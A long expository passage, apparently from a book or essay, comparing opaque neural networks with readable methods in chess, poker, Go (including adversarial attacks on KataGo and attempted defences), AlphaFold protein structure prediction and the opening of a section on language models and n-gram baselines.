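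AlphaZero had a much stronger opponent in chess than AlphaGo had in Go. It played 1,000 games against Stockfish, the leading open-source program, winning 155, losing 6 and drawing 839. If a draw counts as half a win, AlphaZero scored 57.5%, or a lead of about 52 Elo points. This lead may understate the difference in skill, because good chess players draw so often that their ratings bunch together. In shogi, where draws are rare, AlphaZero won 91.2% of its games against the leading program, Elmo, which corresponds to a lead of about 400 points.

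AlphaZero had beaten Stockfish in an earlier match with 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses, but *truth from zero* (2017), a post on a blog by computer scientists, considered the results in Go and shogi greater achievements. Chess programmers complained that the match conditions had handicapped Stockfish. The later matches used longer time limits, and DeepMind added games against a newer version of Stockfish and a version with a strong library of openings. AlphaZero won those too. The comparison still isn't exact, because AlphaZero ran on four of Google's specialised chips and Stockfish on 44 ordinary processor cores.

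The 52 points made no difference to anyone who just wanted a program that could beat every human, since Stockfish could already do that in 2017 with hand-written evaluation rules. But those rules did not make its decisions easy to follow. A person could read how Stockfish scored any one position, but it examined about 60 million positions per second, a thousand times as many as AlphaZero, so nobody could work through all the positions that led to a move.

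In 2020 Stockfish's developers added a neural network small enough to run quickly on an ordinary processor, which gained somewhat under 100 Elo points in their own tests. In 2024 they released a version without any hand-written evaluation, the part that people could read. The Stockfish project says that data from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero, are essential for training its networks. Dropping the readable part made sense for a chess program, because most users want the best move and lose little if they can't read how the program scored a position. It also left no readable program of the same strength under active development, so the gap between readable and black-box programs is even harder to interpret today than it was in 2017.

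### Poker without deep networks

Poker players can't see each other's cards, so a program can't judge a position just by looking ahead. If a player bets only with good cards, opponents soon learn what a bet means, so a good strategy must include bluffing at unpredictable times. Libratus, built by Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm at Carnegie Mellon University, beat four top professionals over 120,000 hands of two-player no-limit Texas hold'em in 2017. Their next program, Pluribus, beat professionals at the six-player game in 2019.

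Both programs learned by a method called counterfactual regret minimisation. Each program plays against itself, and after each hand it works out how much more it would have won with each action it didn't take. It adds these amounts to a running total for each action, called the "regret". If the totals in some situation are 0 for folding, 30 for calling and 10 for raising, then the next time that situation comes up, the program calls with 75% probability and raises with 25%. In a two-player game where one side wins what the other loses, the average of these strategies approaches one that no opponent can beat in the long run. There is no such guarantee for the six-player games that Pluribus won.

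No-limit hold'em has too many situations for a computer to treat each one separately. Brown and Sandholm had their programs group similar hands and bet sizes, work out an overall strategy for the simplified game, and refine it by searching during play. One of these programs, Pluribus, computed its overall strategy in eight days on a single server without graphics processors.

These results show that superhuman play in a hard game doesn't always require a deep network. They are weaker evidence for transparency, because a Libratus strategy is an enormous table of probabilities that nobody could read from beginning to end. The table is more open than a network in one respect, because each number belongs to a situation a person can describe and comes from a calculation a person can repeat. Libratus's method, counterfactual regret minimisation, also may not carry over to Go. Wang, Gleave and colleagues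 (2022) note in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* that it has difficulty with games that have very large numbers of possible positions.

### The weakness in KataGo

Anyone who knows the rules can check whether a program's move is legal and who won the game. Checking whether a move was good is much harder, especially when the program is stronger than any human judge. People trusted the Go programs because they kept winning. One hint of trouble had come in AlphaGo's match with Lee Sedol, when it lost the fourth game after an unexpected move by Lee. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, reported that AlphaGo had made its mistake on move 79 but that its evaluation did not reflect this until about move 87.

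Wang and colleagues deliberately searched for mistakes in KataGo, the strongest Go program available to the public, which David Wu had released in 2019 and which learns much as AlphaZero does. They trained a second program, the adversary, solely to beat it. KataGo's weights stayed fixed, and the adversary learned only from its own moves. The adversary could run KataGo's network on any position, so its search could predict KataGo's replies, but it had no access to the weights. Because it began with random weights and would have lost every game against the full program, the researchers first trained it against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved it to stronger ones as it improved.

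The first adversary exploited a loophole in the scoring by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the rules KataGo had trained on. This worked in 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. After the researchers added a hand-written rule that stopped KataGo from passing until it was safe, the adversary lost all 1,000 games.

They trained another adversary against the corrected program, and it exploited a more serious weakness. This adversary lures KataGo into forming a closed ring around some of the adversary's stones, then surrounds the ring and captures all of it. For most of the game, KataGo's network typically estimates KataGo's chance of winning at more than 99%, often until one move before the capture. The adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, a setting at which KataGo is already much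 stronger than the best humans. More search helped, but KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games with ten million positions per move, which takes over an hour on good home hardware.

Human amateurs easily beat the adversary, which took about 14% as much computing power to train as KataGo. The researchers' project page, *Adversarial policies in Go*, says that the adversary's strategy is simple enough for an amateur to replicate. Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert among the researchers, studied its games and then beat a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server more than 90% of the time, without a computer's help. He won even after giving the program nine free stones, a head start with which a human professional would beat anybody. Other players used the strategy against several other leading Go programs.

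The immediate cause of this weakness was a gap in KataGo's training rather than the network's opacity. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a summary of later research on the problem, Wu explained that rings rarely occur when KataGo plays against itself, so the network gets too little training on them. Programs without neural networks can also have weaknesses. In 2017, Viliam Lisý and Michael Bowling showed that several no-limit poker programs, built by solving simplified versions of the game, lost heavily to an opponent designed to exploit them.

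Opacity did make the weakness hard to find, though. Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo for years, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited it before. If KataGo had used written rules to judge whether a group was safe, a careful reader might have noticed that they failed for rings. Opacity also made the weakness hard to repair. A single explicit rule dealt with early passing, because a programmer can control passing from outside the network. But nobody could find and correct the part of the network that determines whether a ring of stones will survive, so Wu had to try to train the weakness away.

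### Attempts to repair it

From December 2022, Wu had KataGo play a small share of its practice games, at first 0.08%, from positions in which the trick was under way. The new versions soon beat the original adversary. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, and it began winning again with a slightly different ring.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence and two others. For one, they alternated over nine rounds between training KataGo against the latest adversary and training the adversary against the new KataGo. For the other, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, in case the weakness came from the way convolutional networks combine information from small neighbourhoods of the board. They trained a new adversary against each defended program.

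| Program attacked | Positions searched per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, May 2023, practice with rings | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, May 2023, practice with rings | 100,000 | 17.5% |
| KataGo, December 2023, more practice | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024, more practice | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after the nine-round arms race | 65,536 | 42% |
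| New program with a vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

All the winning adversaries in the table used some kind of ring. Wu's comment suggests that the defences kept failing because KataGo learned to handle the examples it had practised and did not generalise well to others. Rings vary in size and in what is inside and around them, and the number of combinations is enormous, but a person who understands the idea can handle nearly all of them.

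Tseng and colleagues also found an unrelated weakness. In what they call the gift attack, KataGo gives away two stones for no reason and then can't recapture because of a rule against repeating an earlier position. An adversary using this attack beat the December 2023 version in 91% of games when KataGo searched 512 positions per move. Wu found that the network's outputs did not change when he changed the repetition rule. The rule matters in very few positions, and the network had apparently never learned to take it into account in those.

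The defences helped somewhat. After the arms race, an adversary trained from an earlier starting point won 81% of games against a KataGo that searched 512 positions per move, but only 4% when KataGo searched 4,096. Attackers also needed more computing power than before. Still, Tseng and colleagues concluded that no defended program was as robust as a human, who would not fall for these tricks.

The newest version of KataGo in those tests dates from May 2024. In July 2026 KataGo lost a match to a human, though apparently for different reasons. Son's *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo* reports that Shin, the world's top-ranked player, told reporters beforehand that humans can't beat AI in an even game. He therefore received a handicap of two stones, worth about 18 points. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports that some analysts thought even six stones might be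 necessary, but Shin lost the first game and won the next two. He won the last by playing calmly for territory, and the newspaper doesn't mention a ring. Three games are too few to establish how strong KataGo is, and Shin said he wasn't confident of beating it consistently with two stones. But the result suggests that even after years of using KataGo, people had only a rough idea of how far ahead of the best human it was.

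### What researchers have recovered from the networks

AlphaGo Zero's training games gave researchers some idea of what it had learned. It rediscovered standard corner sequences that humans had worked out over centuries, and later preferred variations that nobody had known. Ladders, long chases across the board, are among the first things a human beginner learns, but AlphaGo Zero mastered them only late in its training.

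In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), Thomas McGrath and colleagues studied the neural network in the chess version of AlphaZero, mainly by probing. They took a concept that human chess players use, recorded the activity of the network's neurons on many positions, and tested whether a simple formula could calculate the concept from that activity. If a formula can do this, the network contains the information in an accessible form. They recovered many human concepts this way, although AlphaZero had never seen a human game. Many of these concepts emerged at about the same stage of training as AlphaZero's knowledge of openings.

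Probing has limits, some of which the researchers discuss. The network may contain information without using it to choose moves. Researchers can also probe only for concepts that somebody has already thought of. Tseng and colleagues report that the best Go programs do not represent rings, so a probe might have revealed that KataGo had no general representation of them, but only if somebody had thought to test for one.

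In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Lisa Schut and colleagues searched AlphaZero's internal activity for chess concepts that people did not already have. They looked for patterns that distinguished its plans in complex positions, and kept a pattern only if they could use it to teach another AI program and it was more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human ones. No words existed for these concepts, so the researchers illustrated each with a set of chess puzzles. Four of the world's leading grandmasters attempted some puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then did better on new puzzles of the same kind.

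The study had only four participants, too few to show how much a typical strong player would gain, but it does show that people can be taught some of what a network has learned beyond current human knowledge. The researchers looked only for concepts with a simple mathematical form and assumed that a single concept could explain each plan, so they may have missed a great deal. The concepts they found are far from a complete explanation of why AlphaZero chooses a move.

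Go players have learned from the networks more informally, by practising against them and copying what works. The professional Park Jung-sang told The Korea Times that without ten years of such practice, humans would have struggled against KataGo even with a three-stone handicap. Players can evidently learn a lot from a black box, since they can test a new move by playing it, whether or not anybody can explain it.

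### Why games are a favourable case

Games suit opaque models unusually well. Their rules are exact, so a program can work out precisely what position each move leads to, and its search can correct some of the network's misjudgements before it plays. Programs can also practise almost without limit. AlphaGo Zero played 29 million games against itself in 40 days, and researchers can test a program on as many new games as they have the computing power to generate.

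The winner is also certain without an expert's judgement. Winning is what the players want, so training can use the real goal instead of a substitute. Even so, nobody could tell from KataGo's nearly perfect record that it would lose to a strategy that amateurs can beat. Tseng and colleagues point out that Go should have been a good place to avoid this weakness, because the program plays every practice game against an opponent that is trying to win. They expect robustness to be harder to achieve in less well-defined tasks.

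Errors in games do little harm. Wang and colleagues could make KataGo lose thousands of times and publish instructions for beating it without endangering anyone. They warn that similar failures could have dire consequences in self-driving cars or automated financial trading, where people may first discover a weakness by accident.

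## Protein structure prediction

After Go, DeepMind applied neural networks to predicting the shapes of proteins. *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2* (2021), an article co-written by Mohammed AlQuraishi of Columbia University, who builds such systems, notes that both problems have an enormous number of possibilities, a clear way to score an answer and plenty of data. But a Go program only has to win, whereas biologists want to understand why proteins fold as they do as well as predict the result.

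### Two problems with one name

A protein is a chain of amino acids, called residues. Most chains fold into a compact three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what the protein can do. Reading a protein's amino acid sequence costs a few cents at most, according to *How is AI impacting science?* (Nielsen, 2023), but working out its shape by experiment usually takes months. By 2021 experimenters had found the shapes of about 100,000 different proteins, out of billions of known sequences.

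In 1961 Christian Anfinsen showed by experiment that a protein's sequence encodes its shape, although there are exceptions, so a computer could in principle work out the shape from the sequence. A few years later Cyrus Levinthal pointed out a puzzle about how proteins fold. A chain of 100 residues trying shapes at random would need about 10⁵² years to find the right one, yet most small proteins fold within seconds.

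People use the phrase "protein folding problem" both for predicting a protein's final shape and for explaining how the chain gets there. Explaining it requires identifying which forces drive folding, what route the chain takes and how it avoids getting stuck in a wrong shape. A method could predict every structure perfectly and leave all of that unexplained. AlQuraishi compares a successful predictor to a powerful new experimental technique, because it supplies structures without explaining why proteins have them.

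### Readable methods before AlphaFold

The most transparent method is to simulate the physics. A program calculates the forces between a protein's atoms, uses Newton's laws to move every atom a tiny distance, and repeats this until the chain settles into a low-energy shape. Each term in the calculation stands for something physical, such as the attraction between opposite charges. But the energy formulas are approximate and the number of steps is enormous. Even with specially built computers, researchers had folded only small proteins of 10 to 80 residues from scratch. By about 2010, according to *Starting at Go*, researchers had begun to look for statistical alternatives.

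One of these used evolution. Suppose a positively charged residue at position 12 touches a negatively charged one at position 87. If a mutation makes the residue at position 12 negative, the two will repel and the protein may stop working, unless position 87 changes too. Biologists who compare the same protein in many species therefore tend to find that the two positions have changed together. They can use such pairs to infer which residues touch, without calculating any forces.

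Simple correlations can mislead, though. If residue 12 touches residue 87, and residue 87 touches residue 140, then 12 and 140 will also tend to change together, even if they are far apart. Researchers dealt with this by borrowing the Potts model from statistical physics. It gives every possible sequence a probability:

P(*a*₁, …, *a*ₙ) ∝ exp( Σ *h*ᵢ(*a*ᵢ) + Σ *J*ᵢⱼ(*a*ᵢ, *a*ⱼ) )

Here *a*ᵢ is the amino acid at position *i*, *h*ᵢ measures how well it suits that position, and *J*ᵢⱼ measures how well two amino acids suit positions *i* and *j* as a pair. Researchers choose these values so that the model reproduces how often each pair occurs in real sequences, and they assume as little else as possible. Large *J* values suggest that two residues touch. The *J* values for residues 12 and 140 are small because their contacts with residue 87 already account for the link between them.

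A Potts model of a 100-residue protein has nearly two million *J* values, too many for anyone to read through. But each value belongs to a particular pair of positions, so a biologist can look up the values behind a predicted contact. In this respect the model resembles the table of probabilities that Libratus used for poker.

A physics program would then assemble a shape that fitted the predicted contacts. By 2018 the best teams, including DeepMind with its first version of AlphaFold, had added a neural network between the two stages to turn the evolutionary statistics into estimated distances. The field had therefore given up some transparency before AlphaFold 2.

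### How AlphaFold 2 makes a prediction

Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021), in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, describe the second version, which shares almost nothing with the first. It takes a protein's sequence as input and works roughly as follows:

1. It searches databases for related sequences and lines them up in a table, with a row for each sequence and a column for each position. If experimenters have already solved similar proteins, it can use their structures too.
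2. It sets up another table with an entry for every pair of residues, to hold information about how they lie relative to each other.
3. A stack of 48 network blocks updates both tables. Patterns in the aligned sequences change the entries for pairs of residues, and those entries influence which parts of the sequences the network combines next.
4. Another part of the network builds the structure. It treats each residue as a separate rigid piece, starts with all the pieces at the same point, and moves and rotates them into place. It also predicts the angles of the side chains, the groups of atoms that stick out from the protein's backbone.
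5. The system feeds its results back into the network and repeats the process a few times.
6. For each residue, it estimates the accuracy of its own prediction on a scale from 0 to 100.

Some of this design has a clear rationale. If residues A and B are 5 ångströms (Å, ten-billionths of a metre) apart and B and C are 6 Å apart, then A and C can be at most 11 Å apart. The designers therefore made the network update each pair of residues using the other two sides of the triangles it belongs to. The network learned how a pattern of mutations implies a distance by adjusting 93 million weights during training on about 170,000 known structures. The designers didn't specify this relationship. DeepMind then used a trained network to predict structures for about 350,000 more sequences, kept the confident predictions, and trained the network again from scratch on a mixture of known and predicted structures.

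AlphaFold 2 kept the central idea of the co-evolution models but replaced their formula with what the network learned from the aligned sequences. It took much less from the simulations. A conventional program afterwards uses a model of the forces between atoms to correct physically impossible details, but this does not measurably improve the accuracy of the predictions.

### The 2020 contest

Nielsen mentions earlier claims, from Johns Hopkins University in the 1990s, to have largely solved the prediction problem. Since 1994, researchers have tested their methods in a contest called the Critical Assessment of protein Structure Prediction (CASP). Every two years, the organisers give out the sequences of proteins whose structures experimenters have recently determined but not published, or will soon determine. Teams then have three weeks to submit predictions. Nobody can tune a method to unpublished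 answers, so CASP avoids the problem of reused test sets.

CASP's main score, GDT, is the average of the percentages of residues that a prediction places within 1, 2, 4 and 8 Å of their positions in the experimental structure. If a prediction places 70% of residues within 1 Å, 90% within 2 Å and all of them within 4 Å, it scores (70 + 90 + 100 + 100)/4 = 90. A score of 70 roughly means that the overall shape is right, and a score of 90 that the atomic details are right too.

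For the hardest proteins, which don't resemble any with a known structure, the best median score was about 40 in 2016. The first AlphaFold reached 58.9 in 2018, and AlphaFold 2 reached 87 in 2020. Across all categories, AlphaFold 2 had a median of 92.4.

Jumper and colleagues report that AlphaFold 2's median error for the backbone was 0.96 ångströms (Å), compared with 2.8 Å for the next best of the 146 entries. For scale, a carbon atom is about 1.4 Å wide. With side chains included, the errors were 1.5 Å and 3.5 Å. They also tested AlphaFold 2 on 3,144 chains whose structures had appeared after its training data ended and which had no close relatives in those data. The median backbone error was 1.46 Å. It was larger partly because these were whole chains, whereas CASP scores separate compact sections.

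AlphaFold 2's advantage over transparent methods was probably much larger than the gap of almost 2 Å, because nearly all the leading predictors already used neural networks. Simulation from scratch worked for chains of up to about 80 residues, while AlphaFold 2 correctly predicted the structure of one with 2,180. The jump from 40 to 87 on the hardest proteins is another rough indication, although the contests used different proteins and some teams were already using deep learning in 2016.

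Scientists had also tried much harder to build interpretable methods for protein structure prediction than for most other problems where people defend black boxes. They had worked on it for about 50 years, knew the underlying physics and had good reason to prefer a method that also explained folding. Their failure is good evidence that nobody was about to produce one.

### Checking predictions against experiments

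An experimenter can test a predicted structure without knowing how the network arrived at it. The usual technique is X-ray crystallography, which supplied over 80% of the known structures. In *AlphaFold Has a Data Problem*, Wych explains that researchers get the protein to form a crystal, usually cool it to about −175 °C, and fire X-rays through it. They can use the pattern of scattered rays to calculate a density map, which shows where the electrons are, and then fit a model of the protein to the map.

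*AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses* (Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues, 2023) compared AlphaFold's predictions with 102 density maps. Published structures contain errors, so the researchers calculated the maps without using those structures. They did use AlphaFold predictions to make the maps, so any remaining bias should have favoured AlphaFold. The published structures had an average correlation of 0.86 with the maps, and the predictions had 0.56. Part of the difference came from regions that AlphaFold had slightly bent or shifted, but correcting for this raised the predictions' average only to 0.67.

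The same protein can take slightly different shapes in different crystals, so a prediction that differs from the published structure is not always wrong. But predictions typically differed from published structures by 1.0 Å, while two crystal forms of the same protein typically differed by 0.6 Å. In regions that AlphaFold predicted with at least moderate confidence, 20% of side chains were arranged differently from the published structure and 7% clearly contradicted the map, compared with 6% and 2% for two crystal forms.

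AlphaFold's confidence score gives some warning of these errors. Terwilliger and colleagues measured how far the predicted backbone positions were from the published ones at each level of confidence:

| Confidence score | Median error | Residues more than 2 Å off |
|---|---|---|
| Above 90 | 0.6 Å | 10% |
| 80 to 90 | 1.1 Å | 22% |
| 70 to 80 | 1.5 Å | 33% |
| Below 70 | 3.5 Å | 77% |

The score is informative, but one in ten of the most confident predictions is still more than 2 Å off. An error of that size may not matter to someone comparing distantly related proteins, but it could mislead someone designing a drug to fit a particular pocket. The predictions were also no more reliable in the important places, contradicting the maps at 7% of the 733 residues that publications on these proteins discuss by name, the same share as elsewhere.

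AlphaFold's confidence score comes from the same network as the structure, so nobody can say why one residue gets 93 and another 60. People trust the score because they have compared it with the actual errors for thousands of proteins. This trust is reasonable for proteins similar to those tested, but KataGo was nearly certain of winning games it was about to lose, which shows that a network's estimate of its own success can be badly wrong in unusual cases. AlphaFold also gives very high confidence to only 36% of residues in human proteins, many of which contain regions without a fixed shape, compared with 73% in the bacterium *E. coli*.

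When AlphaFold's prediction disagrees with an experimental structure, the experiment is sometimes at fault. AlphaFold 2 scored below 70 on five of the roughly 100 proteins in the 2020 contest. Three of the five were parts of larger complexes, and experimenters had determined the structures of the other two by nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR), which studies proteins in solution. Nielsen cites a later comparison of 904 human proteins, which found that AlphaFold's predictions were usually more accurate than the NMR structures. Wych adds that crystal structures are models too, and that the X-ray patterns calculated from them differ from the measured ones by about 25% on average. Matching crystal structures perfectly would show that AlphaFold can predict how people model frozen crystals, which is close to what biologists want to know but not the same.

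Crystallographers use AlphaFold's predictions to help determine protein structures from X-ray data. An X-ray detector does not record all the information needed to calculate a density map, but researchers can recover the missing part if they start with a model that resembles the protein. *AlphaFold two years on* reports that predictions have worked as starting models even where every available experimental structure had failed. The predictions save a great deal of work, and researchers can use the X-ray data to find mistakes in them.

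### Proteins with two folds, and drug binding

Some proteins switch between two stable folds, often in response to a signal, and several of them play a part in human diseases. *AlphaFold2's training set powers its predictions of some fold‐switched conformations* reports that AlphaFold-based methods tend to predict one fold accurately and with high confidence but miss the other. Chakravarty, Schafer and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaFold predictions of fold-switched conformations are driven by structure memorization*, combined more than 280,000 predictions from several versions of AlphaFold 2 and 3. The methods still succeeded for only 35% of the fold-switching proteins that were probably in the training data, and some of those successes came from memorised structures.

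According to *Fold-switching proteins*, the models miss alternative folds even when the related sequences contain clear evidence of them. Anyone who knows AlphaFold's design can see that a single run returns a single structure, but nobody can inspect how the network produced that structure to see whether it rests on evolutionary evidence or on a memorised example. This is a real disadvantage of opacity. With a Potts model, a biologist could look for a competing set of contacts among the *J* values.

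Newer systems such as AlphaFold 3, which DeepMind introduced in 2024, take on the harder task of predicting how proteins combine with other molecules, including the small molecules that make up most drugs. Biologists call a molecule that binds to a protein a ligand, and models that predict the two together co-folding models. *On the generalization and usability of cofolding models for GPCR drug discovery* reports that, on one standard benchmark, AlphaFold 3 placed the ligand within 2 Å of its true position in 80.5% of cases, and in 93.2% when the input specified the binding pocket.

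One reason to be cautious about such scores is that *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods* found that the accuracy of co-folding models depends strongly on how similar a test case is to their training data, whichever measure of success the researchers used. In some failures the model never generated the right position for the ligand, and in others it generated the right one but ranked a wrong one higher.

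Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025), in *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, tested whether co-folding models follow physical principles. They changed proteins and ligands in chemically plausible ways and compared the new predictions with the results expected from physics, chemistry and biology. For instance, if a mutation removes the atoms that hold a ligand in place, a model that had learned the physics should stop putting the ligand there. The predictions differed markedly from the expected results, which Masters and colleagues take as a sign that the models may be overfitted to their training data. The adversary that beat KataGo similarly presented a successful network with cases that the usual tests had left out.

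Imperfect predictions can still be useful in drug discovery, because researchers then test candidate molecules in a laboratory. *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes* describes earlier work in which researchers searched for new ligands using either AlphaFold 2 models or experimental structures. Both approaches yielded similar numbers of ligands of similar quality, although AlphaFold 2 models had performed worse in tests on known ligands.

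The research institute Biohub has since released ESMFold2, which goes further than AlphaFold in leaving out built-in knowledge. It doesn't need a table of related sequences for each new protein, because it relies on a network that learned to fill in hidden amino acids in 2.8 billion protein sequences, much as a language model learns from text. Latent Space's *ESM*, a podcast episode with the project's leader, Alex Rives, presents this as another instance of Sutton's bitter lesson. It says the approach beats specialised systems such as AlphaFold 3 on some of the hardest problems, especially the binding of antibodies, which mutate too fast for co-evolution to help much. These are largely the developers' own claims. The hosts also note that part of the training data came from AlphaFold 2, so ESMFold2 still depends indirectly on tables of related sequences.

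### What the networks have learned

In 2022 James Roney and Sergey Ovchinnikov argued that AlphaFold 2 had learned something like physics, in the form of an approximate energy function that gives realistic shapes a low energy and unrealistic ones a high energy. When they gave it candidate structures for a protein but no related sequences, they could use its confidence to rank the candidates by quality very accurately. They argued that the related sequences mainly help it find the right region among an astronomical number of shapes.

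*Proteins with alternative folds reveal blind spots in AlphaFold-based protein structure prediction* disputes this and attributes AlphaFold's predictions to sophisticated pattern recognition. A network could rank candidates well just by learning what published structures usually look like. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers need cases where physics favours one prediction and resemblance to published structures favours another. Proteins with two folds are such cases, since a good energy function should recognise both folds. So are the altered molecules that Masters and colleagues used, although they tested co-folding models, not AlphaFold 2. Both sets of results are evidence against these networks having learned physics in a general form, but the networks may still have learned a rough energy function that works for ordinary proteins.

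AlphaFold 2 can't have succeeded by memorisation alone, though. Nielsen describes tests with OpenFold, an open-source system that closely copies it. OpenFold's developers removed 95% of the known types of protein shape from the training data and retrained the network from scratch. It still did about as well as the first AlphaFold, which had led the field two years earlier, so it must have learned something that carries over to new shapes. When trained on only 1,000 structures chosen at random, it did slightly better than the first AlphaFold, and with 10,000 it roughly matched the version trained on all the data.

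Jumper and colleagues tracked AlphaFold 2's progress by extracting a structure after each of its 48 blocks. For LmrP, a bacterial protein, the network found the right shape early on. For Orf8, a protein from the virus that causes Covid-19, it changed the shape several times and needed almost all the blocks. These intermediate structures show when the network arrives at an answer but not what led it there. They also don't show how the protein folds in nature, because the network starts with all the residues at a single point, which never happens in a real protein.

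Biohub's researchers studied the network behind ESMFold2 using sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity into many separate features, few of which are active at once. According to Latent Space, some features respond to a single kind of amino acid, others to common local shapes such as helices, and others to an entire type of fold. One group responds to proteins that bind DNA, even when their sequences and shapes differ. About 686 features concern regions that have no fixed shape. Biologists already had names for most of this, so the features show that the network has learned real biology, but they don't yet explain how it predicts a structure.

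Nielsen gives an example of a complete explanation, but for a tiny network. Neel Nanda and Tom Lieberum trained it to add numbers on a clock with 113 hours, then spent weeks working out how it did so. The network turned the numbers *x* and *y* into waves and chose the *z* that made cos(2π*k*(*x* + *y* − *z*)/113) as large as possible for certain values of *k*, which happens when *z* is the correct sum. Nielsen wonders whether researchers might one day find new principles of protein structure in a system like AlphaFold in the same way. But AlphaFold has 93 million weights, and nobody knows in advance what the explanation should look like.

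### Prediction without explanation

Duede's defence of opaque models covers crystallographers who start from an AlphaFold prediction, because they then test it against X-ray data. But DeepMind has published a database of over 200 million predicted structures, and *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science* says that most of its users take the structures at face value. A drug company, for example, may test the molecules it designs around a predicted structure without testing the structure itself. Several biologists, however, told Nielsen that nobody would accept a prediction as true on its own. Laboratories probably differ in how they treat predictions, so Duede's defence is stronger for some than for others.

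*The Epistemology of AI-driven Science* asks whether such untested structures count as scientific knowledge. It sets out three claims that can't all be true:

- AlphaFold can produce scientific knowledge.
- An untested prediction is scientific knowledge only if it follows from a theory, law or mechanism that is itself scientific knowledge.
- Scientific knowledge can't be completely inaccessible to every human being.

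The paper gives up the last claim and suggests that science can know a principle of folding that is hidden in a network and that no scientist understands. This assumes that AlphaFold contains such a principle, which its failures with proteins that have two folds make doubtful. It would be simpler to say that a prediction is a hypothesis with a known error rate. The paper objects that knowing the odds of a lottery isn't the same as knowing that your ticket will lose. That may be right about the word "knowledge", but a scientist can still use good odds to decide whether to spend months on an experiment.

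Sullivan's *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* illustrates her idea of link uncertainty with a simple model by the economist Thomas Schelling. He put two kinds of coins on a checkerboard and moved any coin if fewer than 30% of its neighbours were of its own kind. The board ended up segregated. The model showed that mild preferences could produce segregated neighbourhoods, but not that they had done so in any real city, because nobody had yet gathered the evidence. In Sullivan's view, a lack of evidence connecting a model to the world is a greater obstacle to understanding than a neural network's complexity.

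On Sullivan's view, AlphaFold should do well, since CASP and thousands of later structures link its predictions to real proteins. But that evidence concerns only finished shapes. The training data contain no record of proteins folding, and no experiment has linked the network's internal steps to how a protein chain folds in a cell. Sullivan's argument therefore supports using AlphaFold to learn what shapes proteins have, but does not support the claim that it explains how they fold.

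Justin (2024), in *Deep Learning in Science*, is more pessimistic than Sullivan. He relies partly on the philosopher Florian Boge, who distinguishes between how a network turns input into output and what it has learned about the data. Nobody can follow every step of a climate simulation or a deep network. With a deep network, scientists also don't know which properties of the data guide its predictions, so if it has discovered something important, they can't tell what it is.

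Justin illustrates the difference with two experiments that the philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta compared. In the 1980s, researchers recorded neurons in a monkey's brain while it reached for one of eight buttons. They used a simple formula to turn each neuron's activity into an arrow, and the sum of the arrows closely matched the direction of the monkey's arm. Because the researchers had chosen the formula, its success was evidence that they had picked out features of neural activity that matter for movement. In a later experiment, monkeys moved a cursor using signals from their brains, and they did better when a neural network translated the signals than when a readable formula did. But the researchers learned nothing new from the network about how the brain controls movement.

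Co-evolution models and AlphaFold differ in much the same way. A Potts model predicts structures less accurately than AlphaFold but shows which pairs of residues the prediction depends on. Justin grants that researchers can extract some information from a network afterwards, and the features in Biohub's network suggest that they can extract quite a lot. So he is right to be pessimistic about the present, but less so about the future.

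DeepMind succeeded in predicting the structures of most proteins that have a single stable shape. Explaining how proteins fold remains an open problem, and Nielsen says that a model with 93 million learned weights is not a theory in the usual sense. AlQuraishi considers the possibility that each fold results from so many interactions between atoms that no general principle covers them all, in which case even a perfect simulation would not give people the kind of understanding they want. He also notes that biologists already have useful generalisations, such as the tendency of chains to form helices and sheets and the role of water-repelling residues in holding a protein together. In the 1960s, when structures came from experiments rather than neural networks, Richard Feynman complained that scientists had discovered the exact arrangement of the atoms in certain proteins and still couldn't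 see why they worked.

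## Language models

A language model calculates how likely each possible word is to come next in a text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude write by picking a word according to those probabilities, adding it to the text and repeating the process. Neural networks outperform methods whose workings people can read by at least as much in language as in Go. But when a chatbot recommends a treatment or drafts a contract, its answer can't be checked against a final score, as in Go, or a structure measured from a crystal, as in protein folding.

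### Predicting the next word

Developers first train the network to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in existing text. They can check each prediction against the text, so they do not need to supply the correct answers separately. They then train the network further, for instance to follow instructions or solve problems.

Researchers use a measure called perplexity to test how well a model predicts text it has not seen:

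perplexity = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*)

Each *p* is the probability the model gave to a token that occurred. Suppose the model gave the next three tokens in a passage probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/64, and the cube root of 64 is 4, so the perplexity is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. A model that gave a probability of 1 to every token that occurred would have a perplexity of 1.

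The main readable alternative is the *n*-gram model, which just counts. Liu, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Infini-gram*, give its simplest form:

P(word | context) = count(context followed by word) / count(context)

If "was born in" occurs 2,000 times in a collection of text and "London" follows it 60 times, an n-gram model gives "London" a probability of 3%. A 5-gram model uses the previous four tokens as context. Longer contexts provide more information, but most long phrases never occur twice, so their counts are too small to give reliable probabilities. A table of 5-gram counts for 1.4 trillion tokens would fill 28 terabytes, which is too much for anyone to read, but anyone can check a single prediction by looking up the passages behind it.

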